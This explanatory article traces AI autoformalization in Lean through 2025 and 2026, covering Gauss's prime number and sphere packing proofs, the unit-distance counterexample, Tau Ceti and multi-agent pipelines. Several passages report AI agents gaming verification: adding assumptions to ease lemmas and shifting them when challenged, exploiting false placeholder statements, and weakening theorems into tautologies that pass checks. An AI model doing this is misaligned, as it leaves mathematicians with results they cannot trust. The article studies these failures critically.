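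The company said much less about how Gauss works. Someone who attended a talk at MIT that September found it very light on technical details, and people in the thread could only guess whether Gauss was a newly trained model or a set of tools around existing ones. When someone there asked about the cost, nobody from the company answered.

### The argument over the code

Lean users praised the result and criticized the code, often in the same message. Kontorovich, who had heard about the result from the company some weeks earlier, called it a great achievement with many caveats. Matthew Ballard's first comment in the thread was "Those are some monster proof bodies." Proofs in a well-organized library are short because they cite general lemmas, and a proof that runs for pages is hard to read, reuse or repair.

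The complaints became more specific as people examined the files. Filippo Nuccio searched for the words `structure` and `class`, which Lean programmers use to bundle related objects and properties under one name, and found neither. He would have expected a human team to invent some useful abstractions in a project of that size. Rute counted about 30 definitions, all basic and some trivial. David Renshaw ran a tool that tries to replace each step of a proof with a single existing lemma. Its top findings included a lemma that duplicated another in the project and two that followed trivially from existing results.

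Kim Morrison asked whether Gauss could update the project to the latest version of Mathlib, where one of the files already failed to compile. Mathlib changes constantly, so proofs soon stop working with it unless someone maintains them. Morrison considered such repairs a condition for autoformalizers to take part in the wider community. Wrenna Robson thought the code was so badly designed that it was nearly useless in itself, and that the cause was probably a lack of training rather than ability. Poiroux had answered the questions about who wrote what, but nobody from the company replied to these criticisms in the thread.

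The criticisms matter for people who want to build on the code, and in that respect they were largely right. Bad organization doesn't weaken the proof as evidence that the theorem is true. But mathematicians hardly doubted the strong prime number theorem, which they have known for more than a century and which Song and Yao had already formalized, so much of the value of a Lean proof lay in what other people could build on it.

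Rute also objected to comparing three weeks with eighteen months. Many volunteers had joined PNT+ to learn Lean, and a project that cleans and reviews its code for Mathlib has a different goal from one that tries to prove the theorem as fast as possible. He worried too that a company could "scoop" volunteers and leave them to find something else to learn on. When he asked Buzzard how he would feel if this happened to his formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard answered, "I would be elated!"

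Buzzard was much less sure that agents could handle definitions, especially in Mathlib's style. Rute expected a project with as many definitions as Fermat's Last Theorem to be "a very different beast" and did not think Gauss's approach would currently scale to it. These doubts were reasonable, because the strong prime number theorem needs long chains of estimates but almost no new concepts, and the humans who guided Gauss had to understand the proof. Ballard guessed that experts would keep designing the structures while agents filled in the proofs. By February 2026 Gauss had worked on a formalization of about 200,000 lines, according to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026).

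A month after the announcement, PNT+ members assessed a much weaker piece of AI-assisted work. *Formalizing Selberg Sieve Weights & Errors in Lean 4* (Jefferson, 2025) presented a Lean framework for studying gaps between primes. The code compiled, contained no `sorry` and used only the standard axioms. Yaël Dillies nonetheless judged its main statement essentially vacuous and advised Jefferson to prove only theorems that an expert had stated. Kontorovich added that compilation "is not a catch-all certificate."

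### What the volunteers did next

The day after the announcement, Kontorovich (2025), in *Merging with Morph*, asked for someone to add the result to PNT+. He thought that the project lacked only the Borel–Carathéodory theorem and would need about 1,000 of Gauss's 22,000 lines. He also apologized to Song, who had claimed the task of formalizing that theorem and had been beaten to it. By January 2026, the *Prime Number Theorem And* blueprint contained a complete written proof of the strong form, and its notes credited Math, Inc.'s code for only one lemma, Cauchy's formula for a derivative. The volunteers may have borrowed more without marking it, but there is little sign that they adopted Gauss's code wholesale.

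They also moved on to a different kind of theorem. The strong form states that some constant c works but doesn't give its value, so nobody can use it to bound the error for a particular x. Song and Yao's value of 1/3653 doesn't help much in practice. At x = 10^100 it makes the exponential factor about 0.996, and x must have about 5.8 million digits before the factor falls below 0.37. To prove a result for every number, and not just for all sufficiently large ones, mathematicians need good explicit constants and a computer check of the small cases. Tao (2026), in *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network*, gives the example of odd numbers as sums of three primes. Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is such a sum, and Harald Helfgott needed explicit estimates to extend this to every odd number above 5.

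Papers on explicit estimates use each other's constants, so one numerical error can spread through many of them. Tao began collecting these results in a single Lean repository, hosted within PNT+, so that a better constant in one paper could eventually update all the others. He compared the repository to a living spreadsheet. The work is tedious, and most of the intermediate results are not needed in Mathlib. Tao saw both as reasons to rely on AI more heavily than he would otherwise advise.

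An early test concerned the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to n, which is 2520 for n = 10 and whose logarithm is ψ(n). The claim was that this number is never highly abundant when n is above 89,693² (about 8 billion), meaning that some smaller number has divisors that add up to at least as much. Tao split the proof into 14 tasks on January 7, 2026 (*Update on tertiary estimate projects*, 2026), and a volunteer posted a proof of one of them about ninety minutes later.

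One of the inequalities to be proved turned out to be false. Tao had proposed that a certain product was at least 1 + 3.37ε − 0.01ε² for small ε. Pietro Monticone could prove it with 3.36 but not with 3.37, and gave the original to Aristotle, Harmonic's system, which immediately disproved it. Tao had left slightly too little margin. The coefficient of ε would be 3 + 3/8 = 3.375 if several factors of 1.000675 in the product were exactly 1 and a tiny negative term were absent, but it is actually about 3.3669. Tao realized that he had simplified the expression for human readers, when an AI system could handle the messy version directly.

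The finished theorem still depends on an estimate by Pierre Dusart that the repository states but does not prove. In January, Tao (2026) wrote in *Personal log* that the project was very far from being able to formalize the estimate. Some other results from this work are now in Mathlib, including Chebyshev's bounds on ψ(x) and π(x). In August 2026 the organizers began moving the explicit estimates to a separate repository, according to *PrimeNumberTheoremAnd*, the project's package page.

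In his May 2026 slides, Tao sorted formal proofs into four levels of quality. Mathlib is at the top, followed by projects such as PNT+, then by quick prototypes such as the explicit-estimates network. The lowest level is the "bare proof", which shows that a theorem is true but has no organized structure and is hard to move into a better library. He did not name Gauss's proof as an example, but the description closely matches the complaints of September 2025.

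The network also had a problem that Gauss's supervisors had met on a smaller scale. Its files contain many published results with `sorry` in place of a proof, and some of these results were stated incorrectly. False statements can be used to prove anything, and Tao reports that autoformalizers often used them this way. People usually noticed at once because the proof was suspiciously easy, but in a few cases they found the error only when later, difficult theorems also became easy to prove.

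## Late 2025 to summer 2026: AI agents in community projects

People had to keep revising the blueprint for the strong prime number theorem so that Gauss could formalize the proof. Five months later, in February 2026, Math, Inc. announced that a newer version of Gauss had finished formalizing another large proof from a blueprint that nobody had adapted for Gauss. A team of mathematicians and volunteers had written that blueprint and the first 20,000 lines of code, and did not know that the company was working on the rest.

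### Sphere packing in dimensions 8 and 24

The Kepler conjecture is about balls in ordinary space, but the same question can be asked in any dimension. Until 2016 nobody had answered it above dimension 3, as Cohn (2016) recounts in *A conceptual breakthrough in sphere packing*. That March, in *The sphere packing problem in dimension 8*, Viazovska (2016) proved that no packing in eight dimensions is denser than the E8 lattice packing. The balls are centered at the points whose eight coordinates are either all whole numbers or all halfway between whole numbers, and add up to an even number. The nearest centers are √2 apart, so the balls have radius √2/2. There is one center per unit of volume, and the balls fill π⁴/384 of the space, about 25%. Within days, she and four colleagues proved that the Leech lattice packing is the densest in dimension 24, where it fills only about 0.2% of the space.

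A bound that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003 reduces the problem to finding one function. Suppose that f(x) is zero or negative whenever x is at least √2 from the origin, and that its Fourier transform f̂ is never negative. Take a packing whose centers form a lattice and are at least √2 apart, and let V be the volume per center. By the Poisson summation formula,

Σ f(x) = (1/V) Σ f̂(y),

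where x runs over the centers and y over a related lattice. On the left, only the term f(0) can be positive. On the right, no term is negative. So f(0) ≥ f̂(0)/V, which means that there are at most f(0)/f̂(0) centers per unit of volume. A longer version of the argument covers packings that are not lattices. Since E8 has exactly one center per unit of volume, any such function with f(0) = f̂(0) proves that nothing is denser.

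The inequalities must then be equalities, so f must be zero at every distance between centers in E8 (√2, √4, √6 and so on). Viazovska built her "magic" function from integrals of modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions from number theory. She multiplied the integrals by sin²(π|x|²/2), which is zero whenever |x|² is an even number.

Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, met Viazovska after a lecture by Kevin Buzzard in Lausanne in November 2023. They began formalizing her proof in early 2024, partly so that Hariharan could learn the mathematics from its author. Chris Birkbeck, Seewoo Lee, Gareth Ma and Bhavik Mehta joined them. Lee supplied a more algebraic proof of the final inequalities, which looked easier to formalize than the original. The team kept the code private until June 2025 so that other people's contributions would not affect Hariharan's master's thesis.

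By then they had defined packings, density, the E8 lattice and the magic function, and they had written the formal statement:

```lean
theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
    SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density
```

`SpherePackingConstant 8` is the least upper bound of the densities of all packings in dimension 8. The density of a packing is the share of a ball that it fills, in the limit as the ball grows. People wrote all of these definitions.

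The missing pieces included a proof that the two parts of the magic function are their own Fourier transforms, up to sign. The usual argument moves an integral from one path in the complex plane to another. Mathlib supported this for rectangles, which had been enough for the PNT+ volunteers. The paths in this proof have a different shape and touch the real line, where the modular forms are undefined.

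*Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gauss proved this and everything else that remained in five days. The team had expected to need another six months. The code grew to 80,000 lines, and a clean-up reduced it to 60,000. In *Discussion for Autoformalization*, a thread Hariharan (2026) opened on the Lean community's chat site, Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. wrote that the company had given Gauss no mathematical hints. People had asked Gauss to move the project to a newer version of Lean, and Poiroux had merged its code with the team's latest changes by hand. He declined to share the intermediate versions, so outsiders cannot tell how often Gauss failed or how much computing it used.

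Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional theorem in two weeks. Math, Inc. reports that Gauss was given only the original paper and searched the literature by itself when it needed more. The whole formalization grew from about 70,000 lines to about 200,000, after Gauss had cut its own code from a peak of 500,000. Of the two results, the 24-dimensional one is better evidence that an agent could work without a blueprint. However, its proof closely follows the one in dimension 8, and the definition of a packing and much of the theory of modular forms were already in Lean.

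### How the team found out

The maintainers give their side in the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*. In the autumn of 2025 they were glad to have help from AI companies. Harmonic gave them access to Aristotle, and volunteers used it to write several contributions. In a first meeting with Math, Inc., the maintainers learned that Gauss had already filled 30 of their `sorry` placeholders, including one for a contour integral that had held them up for months. The company submitted only some of these proofs to the project, and then the maintainers stopped hearing from it and assumed it had lost interest. In December, Hariharan and Viazovska publicly invited AI companies to take part.

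On January 29, 2026, Jesse Han, the chief executive of Math, Inc., emailed Hariharan to suggest coffee the next morning. Hariharan brought his PhD adviser, Jeremy Avigad. Han asked for help with dimension 24. Hariharan suggested finishing dimension 8 first, and Han told him that Gauss had already finished it.

In Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, Poiroux said the company was too small to improve its system and contribute to the project at the same time. He said it chose to work on the system, then tested the new version on Viazovska's proof and was surprised to get a complete formalization. In the excitement, he said, they had not fully considered the consequences, and he could see why it looked like deliberate secrecy. The company's announcement describes finishing the project as a goal it set itself after the early successes. Both accounts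 can be true, since a team can be surprised to reach its goal. But if finishing the project was the goal, the company could have told the project's team.

The team spent the following weeks checking the code. They confirmed that Gauss had not altered any of their definitions and that the proof used only the standard axioms, and they looked for tricks that might have made Lean accept an invalid proof. David Renshaw ran the code through a separate checking program. The team agreed to a joint announcement only after these checks, and it came out on February 23.

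### Speed and certainty, credit and usable code

Jason Rute had worried in September that a company might "scoop" volunteers. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) quotes Matthew Ballard, who now called what had happened a "drive-by proving". Avigad, who directs an institute that promotes these technologies, did not object to the use of AI. Most of the team were early in their careers, and they had put almost two years of planning into a result that the company could have presented as a success for its product. They had also planned to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of the formalization.

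Avigad went further and called the formalization by itself "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted the theorem. The participants wanted to understand the proof better and to build a library that others could use. If people considered the project finished, nobody would have much reason to do the remaining work, which is slow and earns little recognition.

There was a lot of that work. Birkbeck asked another AI system to list the new definitions in Gauss's code, and it found 161. Most were trivial, such as a name for the set of complex numbers with positive real part, and had no supporting lemmas. Such lemmas let later proofs use a definition without unfolding it each time. One of the few definitions with any support was a less general version of something already in Mathlib. Hariharan and colleagues also found single proofs hundreds of lines long, and separate proofs of facts like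 4 = 2 + 2. They report that Gauss's proof was easier to generate than to shorten from 80,000 lines to 60,000.

On February 4, before the public announcement, Buzzard (2026) made the most direct case for speed in *sloplib* by asking other Lean users what exactly would go wrong if AI systems wrote and maintained a huge library of ugly but correct code. His own project on Fermat's Last Theorem needed a lot of theory about elliptic curves, and progress was slow. He also said that AI systems were solving Erdős problems in Lean but could not attempt the Langlands program, a major area of number theory, because Lean lacked the definitions needed to state its problems. He suspected that fewer than a thousand more definitions would be enough to state the big new theorems in every area. People would take several years to write them, while AI might take several months. He thought that even a tool that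 could only report that a paper's main theorems were true would have a terrific effect on mathematics.

Some replies raised practical concerns. Joseph Myers suspected that bloat would compound. If long proofs, needless lemmas and near-duplicates make each layer of a library ten times as long as it should be, a proof that depends on three layers could be a thousand times too long. Michael Rothgang wrote that in differential geometry the definitions are the hardest part, and that there were too few people to clean up nearly finished code. Birkbeck worried that such a library would discourage people from contributing to Mathlib, since anyone who polished a result might be told that an AI had already done it.

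Shreyas Srinivas had spent less than three hours guiding an OpenAI model through the proof of a famous theorem in distributed computing, which says that no fixed procedure can guarantee agreement between computers if one of them may fail. The model started well, but then it added assumptions that made important lemmas easier to prove. When Srinivas objected, it moved the assumptions to other lemmas or changed the definitions. Buzzard reasonably asked how he knew that a better model wouldn't solve the problem, and in February nobody could answer.

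For sphere packing, the objections were stronger than the case for speed, because nobody needed the added certainty of a formal proof and others could not yet build on the code quickly. The company did agree to share the credit and help clean up the code, and Avigad described the community as cautiously optimistic. The case for speed is stronger when an AI system has just produced a proof and few people have read it.

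### The unit-distance counterexample

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced such a proof, in which an internal model refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the conjecture as simple to explain and mathematically deep. Erdős conjectured that for some constant C and all large n, at most n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. The exponent slowly falls toward 1 as n grows.

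The best arrangements Erdős knew came from a square grid. Each point of a grid has four neighbors at distance 1 but 16 at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² and each sum gives eight neighbors when the order and signs vary. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances. Using a number with more such sums gives more unit distances, but the gain grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

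OpenAI's model used grids from more complicated number systems, called number fields, and projected them onto the plane. A field's degree f measures how far it extends the ordinary fractions. Morrison's outline accompanying the formal problem, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, gives the two key estimates. The number of points n is at most e^(Bf), and the number of unit distances is at least n · e^(γf/2)/2, where B and γ are positive constants. With δ = γ/(4B), n^δ is at most e^(γf/4), which is smaller than e^(γf/2)/2 once f is large. So there are at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, with the same δ for infinitely many n.

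This requires suitable fields of arbitrarily high degree with the same B and γ. The model obtained them using number theory from the 1960s. A certain group measures how far a field can be extended in a controlled way, and if the group is infinite, there are infinitely many such fields. Let d be the number of generators that the group needs and r the number of relations between them. Golod and Shafarevich proved that a finite group of this kind has d² < 4r. An earlier theorem of Shafarevich gives r ≤ d + 2 for the fields from which the construction starts. A finite group would therefore need d² < 4(d + 2), which is false when d is at least 6 (for d = 6, 36 is not less than 32), so the group is then infinite. A field with d of at least 6 is easy to find. The actual proof uses the same principle but needs a larger d, because it adds relations to control how certain primes factor.

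Eight days after the announcement, the company Logical Intelligence published a 33,087-line formalization by its agent, Aleph Prover, that left only those two theorems unproved. According to the company's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026), the agent started with about 30 such assumptions and reduced them to two. Buzzard read an early version and found that some of the assumed theorems were misstated in Lean, an error the kernel cannot detect. Aleph Prover corrected the statements in a second round.

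In June, Kim Morrison directed agents from three companies to formalize a one-page argument by Levent Alpöge, and they finished in one working day. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* refutes the conjecture as Erdős wrote it but avoids the difficult number theory. It shows that no single constant C works in Erdős's upper bound, but it does not prove a lower bound of n^(1+δ).

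On June 26, Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, announced that he had steered the company's new model, Sol, to a complete formalization that assumed nothing beyond Lean's axioms. It took three weeks and came to 1.2 million lines. In March, *Scaling up autoformalization* (Lichtman, 2026) had called the 24-dimensional sphere packing proof the largest in Lean's history, and this one was several times longer. Alexeev posted the model's original code and the version for the lean-eval leaderboard in *Erdos90*, under the account name plby. Lean FRO's *About* page lists it as a proof with a human in the loop, so it doesn't show what Sol would have done alone.

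To prove Shafarevich's bound, Sol had to formalize a large part of global class field theory, which describes an important family of extensions of a number field. Specialists had been working toward this by hand. Buzzard and Richard Hill had run a summer school on formalizing class field theory in 2025. A year later, one of Buzzard's PhD students had nearly finished the easier local case, but the global case had "seemed like a fantasy".

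A reader who wants to know whether the conjecture is false can skip nearly all of the 1.2 million lines. The formal statement amounts to this:

```lean
theorem erdos_unit_distance_conjecture_false :
    ∃ δ : ℝ, 0 < δ ∧ ∀ N : ℕ,
      ∃ (n : ℕ) (P : Finset (EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 2))),
        N ≤ n ∧ P.card = n ∧ (n : ℝ) ^ (1 + δ) ≤ (unitDist P : ℝ)
```

Here `unitDist P` counts the pairs of points in P at distance 1, and `EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 2)` is the plane with its usual distance. Lean's simpler type for pairs of real numbers, `ℝ × ℝ`, measures distance by the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps, which would make the theorem trivial. If half the points were on the left side of a unit square and half on the right, every point on the left would be at distance 1 from every point on the right, giving n²/4 pairs without any number theory. Morrison points out in the notes to the problem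 which distance it uses.

### How Buzzard changed his mind

By February 2026 Buzzard was asking whether his doubts about agents and definitions came only from experience that might be out of date. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (Xena Project, 2026), he calls Aleph Prover's conditional proof in May an "interesting data point", but Alexeev's code had a much stronger effect on him. He ran it in a sandbox and found that it proved hard theorems about number fields, though the quality of the code ranged from horrible to decent. Mathlib had taken nine years to reach 2.3 million lines, and Sol had written half as much in three weeks. He writes that this was perhaps when "the penny really dropped" and he saw that large AI-written developments of mathematics were inevitable.

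Two weeks later, a correspondent sent Buzzard a 12-page document in which Sol answered a question that Alexander Grothendieck had asked about 60 years before. In an ordinary finite group with n elements, combining any element with itself n times gives the identity. Grothendieck had asked whether the same holds for finite group schemes, which are a geometric generalization of groups. Sol had found a group scheme of order 4 for which it fails. Buzzard replied that he was not reading informal mathematics written by AI and asked for a Lean proof. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line proof from another model, Anthropic's Fable. In less than five minutes he checked that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib and claimed what it should, and that the proof compiled, so he knew that the counterexample was right.

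Alexeev's proof is strong evidence against the view, held by Rute and others the previous September, that agents could not manage long developments full of new concepts. It does less to answer Buzzard's original doubt about definitions, because the final statement mentions only points in the plane and none of the many objects from class field theory that Sol had to define. If Sol had defined one of those objects badly and still completed the proof, the counterexample would stand. A mathematician who wanted to reuse the class field theory would have to check the definitions first.

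### Mathlib's reviewers, Tau Ceti and Palomar

Mathlib could not add code at this rate, because people review every contribution. At the average speed of its first nine years, adding 1.2 million lines would take almost five years. Myers suggested in the February thread that half the work on a contribution comes after its author submits it. Reviewers ask for more general statements, shorter proofs and definitions that fit the rest of the library, and these changes let other people build on the result. AI systems had made code much easier to write but had not made this kind of review much faster.

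Morrison and Johan Commelin had planned a separate repository called "merely-true" in late 2025 but never launched it. In July 2026 the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Mathlib's development, launched Tau Ceti, a more ambitious version of the idea. AI systems write all of its Lean code. People write the roadmaps, which set out what mathematics the library should contain and how to develop it, and other people review every change to a roadmap. Anyone can report a problem in the code, but an agent fixes it.

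AI systems also review the code, using public guidelines written by people. They look for definitions that don't match the mathematics, statements that are true only because they apply to nothing, and "pushing around the lump in the carpet", which Srinivas had seen his model do in February. The other guidelines cover generality, naming, reuse and documentation, the qualities Gauss's code had lacked. Each contribution can add at most 3,000 lines. Tau Ceti follows Mathlib's design decisions but does not submit code to it, though Mathlib's contributors may take and improve any of Tau Ceti's code.

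The weak point is that language models review the work of other language models, and may miss the same errors. The organizers accept that AI-written definitions can't be trusted at first. They expect to gain confidence in a definition as agents prove more theorems about it and connect it to other parts of mathematics. In the February thread, Alex Kontorovich had reported a similar argument by the computer scientist Christian Szegedy, that mathematicians also get definitions wrong, and notice when the theorems that should follow don't. This is plausible for definitions that many people use, but an error in a rarely used definition could survive for a long time. An agent told to finish a roadmap might also work around a problem that would have made a person suspicious.

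Morrison's June project is an early sign that the code is reusable. Its general results about number fields moved into Tau Ceti within a week, leaving only the parts specific to the unit-distance problem in the original repository.

Tau Ceti also has rules for the kind of conflict that arose over sphere packing. People can register what they intend to formalize, and the organizers promise to leave recent research papers to anyone with a credible plan, but they will not hold back on standard graduate-level material. To protect students, the organizers are willing to delete a roadmap or contribution that conflicts with a student's registered project, even from the main library. These rules bind only Tau Ceti, so they would not have stopped Math, Inc. Contributors pay for the AI that writes their code, and the organizers admit that they don't know how to keep this cost from excluding people.

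In April 2026 a developer at the company Axiom described VibeRegistry, a lighter alternative to putting every project in a single library. According to GasStationManager's *Updates*, it lists formalizations that stay in their own repositories, runs Comparator and a similar tool on them, and lets experts sign off on the formal statements. In August, Morrison launched Palomar, a registry of Lean-verified mathematics. Palomar accepts a submission that builds on Tau Ceti only if it specifies one of the library's fixed, tagged versions. Tau Ceti changes constantly, and its untagged versions have had no security audit.

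A registry can accept work much faster than a library because nobody has to make the entries fit together. But two projects may define the same object in slightly different ways, and a theorem from one cannot be used in the other until somebody proves the definitions equivalent. VibeRegistry's developer expected these mismatches to cause problems but thought AI systems might resolve them.

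## Spring to autumn 2026: how teams of agents formalize books and papers

Math, Inc. and OpenAI published little about how their agents had formalized sphere packing and the unit-distance counterexample. During 2026, several research groups built their own systems and described how the systems worked, what they cost and where they failed. Most of these systems run many agents at once and give each a narrow job, such as stating a theorem, proving one lemma or reviewing another agent's code.

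In the largest of these projects, agents translated Darij Grinberg's graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics into Lean in one week (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, 2026). The book has more than 500 pages, and the Lean version has about 130,000 lines. The researchers, most of them at Meta, launched about 30,000 agents, all running Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. A language model first picked 340 definitions and theorems as targets, leaving out lemmas used in only one proof, and the agents formalized all 340.

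### From a PDF to a Lean project

Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure most clearly in *PAPER2LEAN*. They formalized 20 papers on mathematical optimization, which studies how to find the lowest value of a function. Software first converts each PDF into text. An agent then reads the whole paper and lists its assumptions, definitions, algorithms and results, and what each depends on. If the paper uses a construction without defining it, the agent adds a definition to the list. It also copies any assumption stated at the start of a section to every result that relies on it.

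One of the 20 papers introduced FISTA, a method that approaches the minimum of a function in steps. The paper's main theorem bounds the error after k steps by a constant divided by (k + 1)². The agent recorded that this theorem depends on two definitions and four lemmas, some of which depend on further items. As in a blueprint, these dependencies determine the order of work and which items different agents can work on at the same time.

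Definitions come next, and the kernel helps little with them. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) presents Theo, a system that tests definitions much as programmers test small pieces of software. Theo lists the concepts that a paper needs and Mathlib lacks. For each concept, one agent proposes well-known facts that should hold, and several others write competing definitions and try to prove those facts. If no agent can prove a standard fact from a definition, the definition is probably wrong or awkward to use. Theo chooses among the candidates by the share of facts proved, the match in meaning and the length of the code. The test finds only errors that affect the chosen facts.

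An agent can then translate each statement into Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proof. In Paper2Lean, a second agent compares the translation with the original and a third repairs any mismatch, until the second agent finds nothing wrong. In Theo, an agent also translates the Lean code back into English without seeing the original, and another agent compares the two English versions. Before any of these checks, a tool deletes the comments from the code, because a comment about what the code should mean could mislead the agent checking it.

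To prove a statement, Paper2Lean's agents plan the argument, state smaller lemmas and try to prove them. When Lean reports an error, they revise the proof or the plan. They finish everything at one level of the dependency graph before starting on results that use it. Theo works in the opposite direction and proves a theorem from its lemmas while the lemmas still contain `sorry`. If a lemma is too weak for the theorem, the agents find out before they try to prove the lemma.

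Finished work has to fit into a shared project. In Gloeckle and colleagues' system, each agent worked on its own copy of the project and submitted changes of around 100 lines. One reviewing agent compared the statements with the book, and another checked the code. A change entered the main version only if both reviewers approved it and the whole project still compiled. Paper2Lean adds a last stage in which agents shorten the proofs (Lean users call this golfing) and move definitions that several papers share into a common library.

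### One lemma in LeanMarathon

Agents rarely get through these steps in order. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) records what happened to individual lemmas, including one from a paper about primitive sets. A set of whole numbers, such as the primes, is primitive if no member divides another. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured in 1966 that if every member of such a set is at least x, then the sum of 1/(a log a) over the members a is at most 1 + O(1/log x). The 2026 paper that proved this used a method suggested by output from an OpenAI model.

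The proof needs a bound on the zeta function ζ for every u > 0:

−ζ′(1 + u)/ζ(1 + u) ≤ log 2/(2^u − 1).

LeanMarathon keeps its blueprint in a single Lean file, where each lemma has a written version beside its Lean statement. One agent, the blueprinter, reads the paper and writes the whole file with the proofs missing. A simplified entry for this bound, with `zeta` for the zeta function on the real numbers, would look like this:

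```lean
lemma zeta_bound (u : ℝ) (hu : 0 < u) :
    -deriv zeta (1 + u) / zeta (1 + u) ≤ Real.log 2 / (2 ^ u - 1) := by
  sorry
```

A reviewing agent compares the main theorems with a list that people supplied, and proving starts only after the agent approves them. Each lemma whose dependencies are finished then goes to a worker, which compares the Lean statement with the written one and, where it can, tries a few values to look for a counterexample. The worker then tries to prove the statement. It is not allowed to change the statement, but it files a report if it finds a real defect.

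The reports go to a refiner, the only agent that can change statements after the blueprint exists. For this lemma, the refiner reduced the bound to a fact about the Dirichlet eta function, η(s) = 1 − 1/2^s + 1/3^s − …, which equals (1 − 2^(1−s)) ζ(s). Taking logarithms and differentiating at s = 1 + u gives

η′/η = log 2/(2^u − 1) + ζ′/ζ.

Since η is positive, the bound holds exactly when η′ is never negative, so it is enough to show that η increases.

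Mathlib had no such lemma, and Lean's automatic tactics couldn't determine the sign of the derivative. A simple alternative led to a false inequality. The refiner then returned to the paper's own one-sentence argument. It uses the fact that η(s) is the mean of 1/(1 + e^(−X)), where X has a Gamma distribution with parameter s. Increasing s shifts X toward larger values, and 1/(1 + e^(−X)) increases with X, so η(s) increases too.

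Mathlib lacked these facts as well. Over five rounds, the refiner kept adding lemmas needed to prove the one that had failed. The workers then proved them, starting with the most basic, and finished the original bound seven rounds after the first report. The whole formalization took 17 rounds, cost $189 at OpenAI's list prices and produced 3,988 lines.

Zhang and colleagues gave the same paper to Harmonic's Aristotle, which worked for more than 24 hours and returned a 24-line file with its only theorem unproved. Aristotle's report listed the eta result as a missing piece. LeanMarathon ran on GPT-5.5, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from how LeanMarathon organizes the work. Agents sometimes have to add a lot of detail to a proof. For another theorem in the paper, a proof of about 62 lines became roughly 84 lemmas, 22 of them for a step that the paper covers with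 the words "an induction gives".

### When agents lose track of a project

In the textbook project, agents working on three chapters each defined an N-partition, which is a list of N whole numbers in which no number is larger than the one before. The definitions were equivalent but not interchangeable in Lean. After Gloeckle and colleagues' system detected the problem, agents put a shared definition in a separate file, and two chapters switched to it. The third chapter had 8,000 lines of code built on its own definition, so the agents kept that definition and proved it equivalent to the shared one.

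The agents also defined Bender–Knuth involutions twice, and both definitions were wrong. The book spends five pages on these involutions, which change a table of numbers by swapping how often k and k + 1 occur among certain "free" entries of each row. With k = 1, free entries 1, 2, 2 should become 1, 1, 2. One definition ignored the rule for which entries are free. The other changed the wrong 2 and would have produced 1, 2, 1, which is out of order.

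Agents proved the lemmas that were true under the faulty definitions. When a lemma was false, they left counterexamples and reports, but none traced the problem to the definition and fixed it. The group suspects that its instructions overemphasized finishing proofs and that reviewers were too reluctant to allow changes to existing code.

Some agents also tried to prove results that the book only mentions, such as Kasteleyn's formula for counting domino tilings, for which they began developing a whole theory that no target needed. When the rules required agents to record everything that blocked them, they became what the group calls "LLM bureaucrats", documenting why a distant problem prevented progress. Under looser rules, agents took more initiative but also duplicated more work. The group recommends starting with loose rules and tightening them near the end.

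The agents shared a folder of short text files listing open problems. Some agents were assigned to search the project for more, but their searches were too shallow to find the deeper faults. People paused the run a few times and asked separate agents for a detailed report on each unfinished target. The week's work was not fully autonomous, because these people decided which problems deserved attention, though they did not study the proofs themselves.

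Zhang and colleagues dealt with the same problem by restricting what each agent could change. A worker can edit only its own lemma and a small region before it, so one worker's mistake can't damage another's proof. If a new statement breaks a finished proof, the refiner has to remove the whole proof and send the lemma back to a worker. A program also rejects any lemma that no later result uses. This check would have stopped the work on domino tilings.

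An earlier version of LeanMarathon spent about twelve days on a paper about irrational sums, restarted its blueprint eight times and proved none of the four main theorems. The refiner had never seen the paper, so when a lemma failed it invented mathematics that wasn't in the paper. Workers could also give up on any proof they expected to exceed a certain length, and they often did. In the new version, the refiner reads the paper and workers have to name an actual defect before giving up. This version proved all four theorems in about three days. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both changes were necessary, but they made them together, so the comparison can't show whether one alone would have been enough.

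### A weaker theorem can still compile

A weakened statement is harder to notice than a lost agent, which usually leaves a visible gap such as a `sorry` that nobody can remove. All 20 of Paper2Lean's projects compiled without a `sorry`. Four experts in optimization then compared every statement with its source, with two experts examining each paper. Bai and colleagues report that 473 of the 494 statements were faithful. The 21 unfaithful statements, about 4%, came from seven of the papers.

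One of the 21 concerned a point that moves toward a solution over time. The original paper proves that the point converges in a weak sense, and remarks that it also converges in the ordinary sense if a condition called the Kadec–Klee property holds. The agents' theorem assumed this property and then concluded the same property, so its proof was `id`, the function that returns its input. The theorem had passed the automatic check for meaning, although it did not mention the moving point.

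Other statements became weaker during the proof stage. If repeated attempts fail and the planning agent identifies a missing assumption, Paper2Lean may add it to the theorem. This was reasonable for one paper, because the published proof used a condition "by hypothesis" that the theorem did not list. In another case, the agents assumed that a velocity tends to zero, which the paper proves, so the resulting theorem was true but weaker than the original.

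Lean's conventions can also make a formal statement weaker than intended. Lean assigns the value 0 to any infinite series of real numbers that diverges. LeanMarathon's first statement of the conjecture about primitive sets put an upper bound on such a series, so a divergent series would have satisfied it. The repaired version required the series to converge. In another lemma, a statement was meant to restrict how a random process moves from number to number, but a process that never moves also satisfied it.

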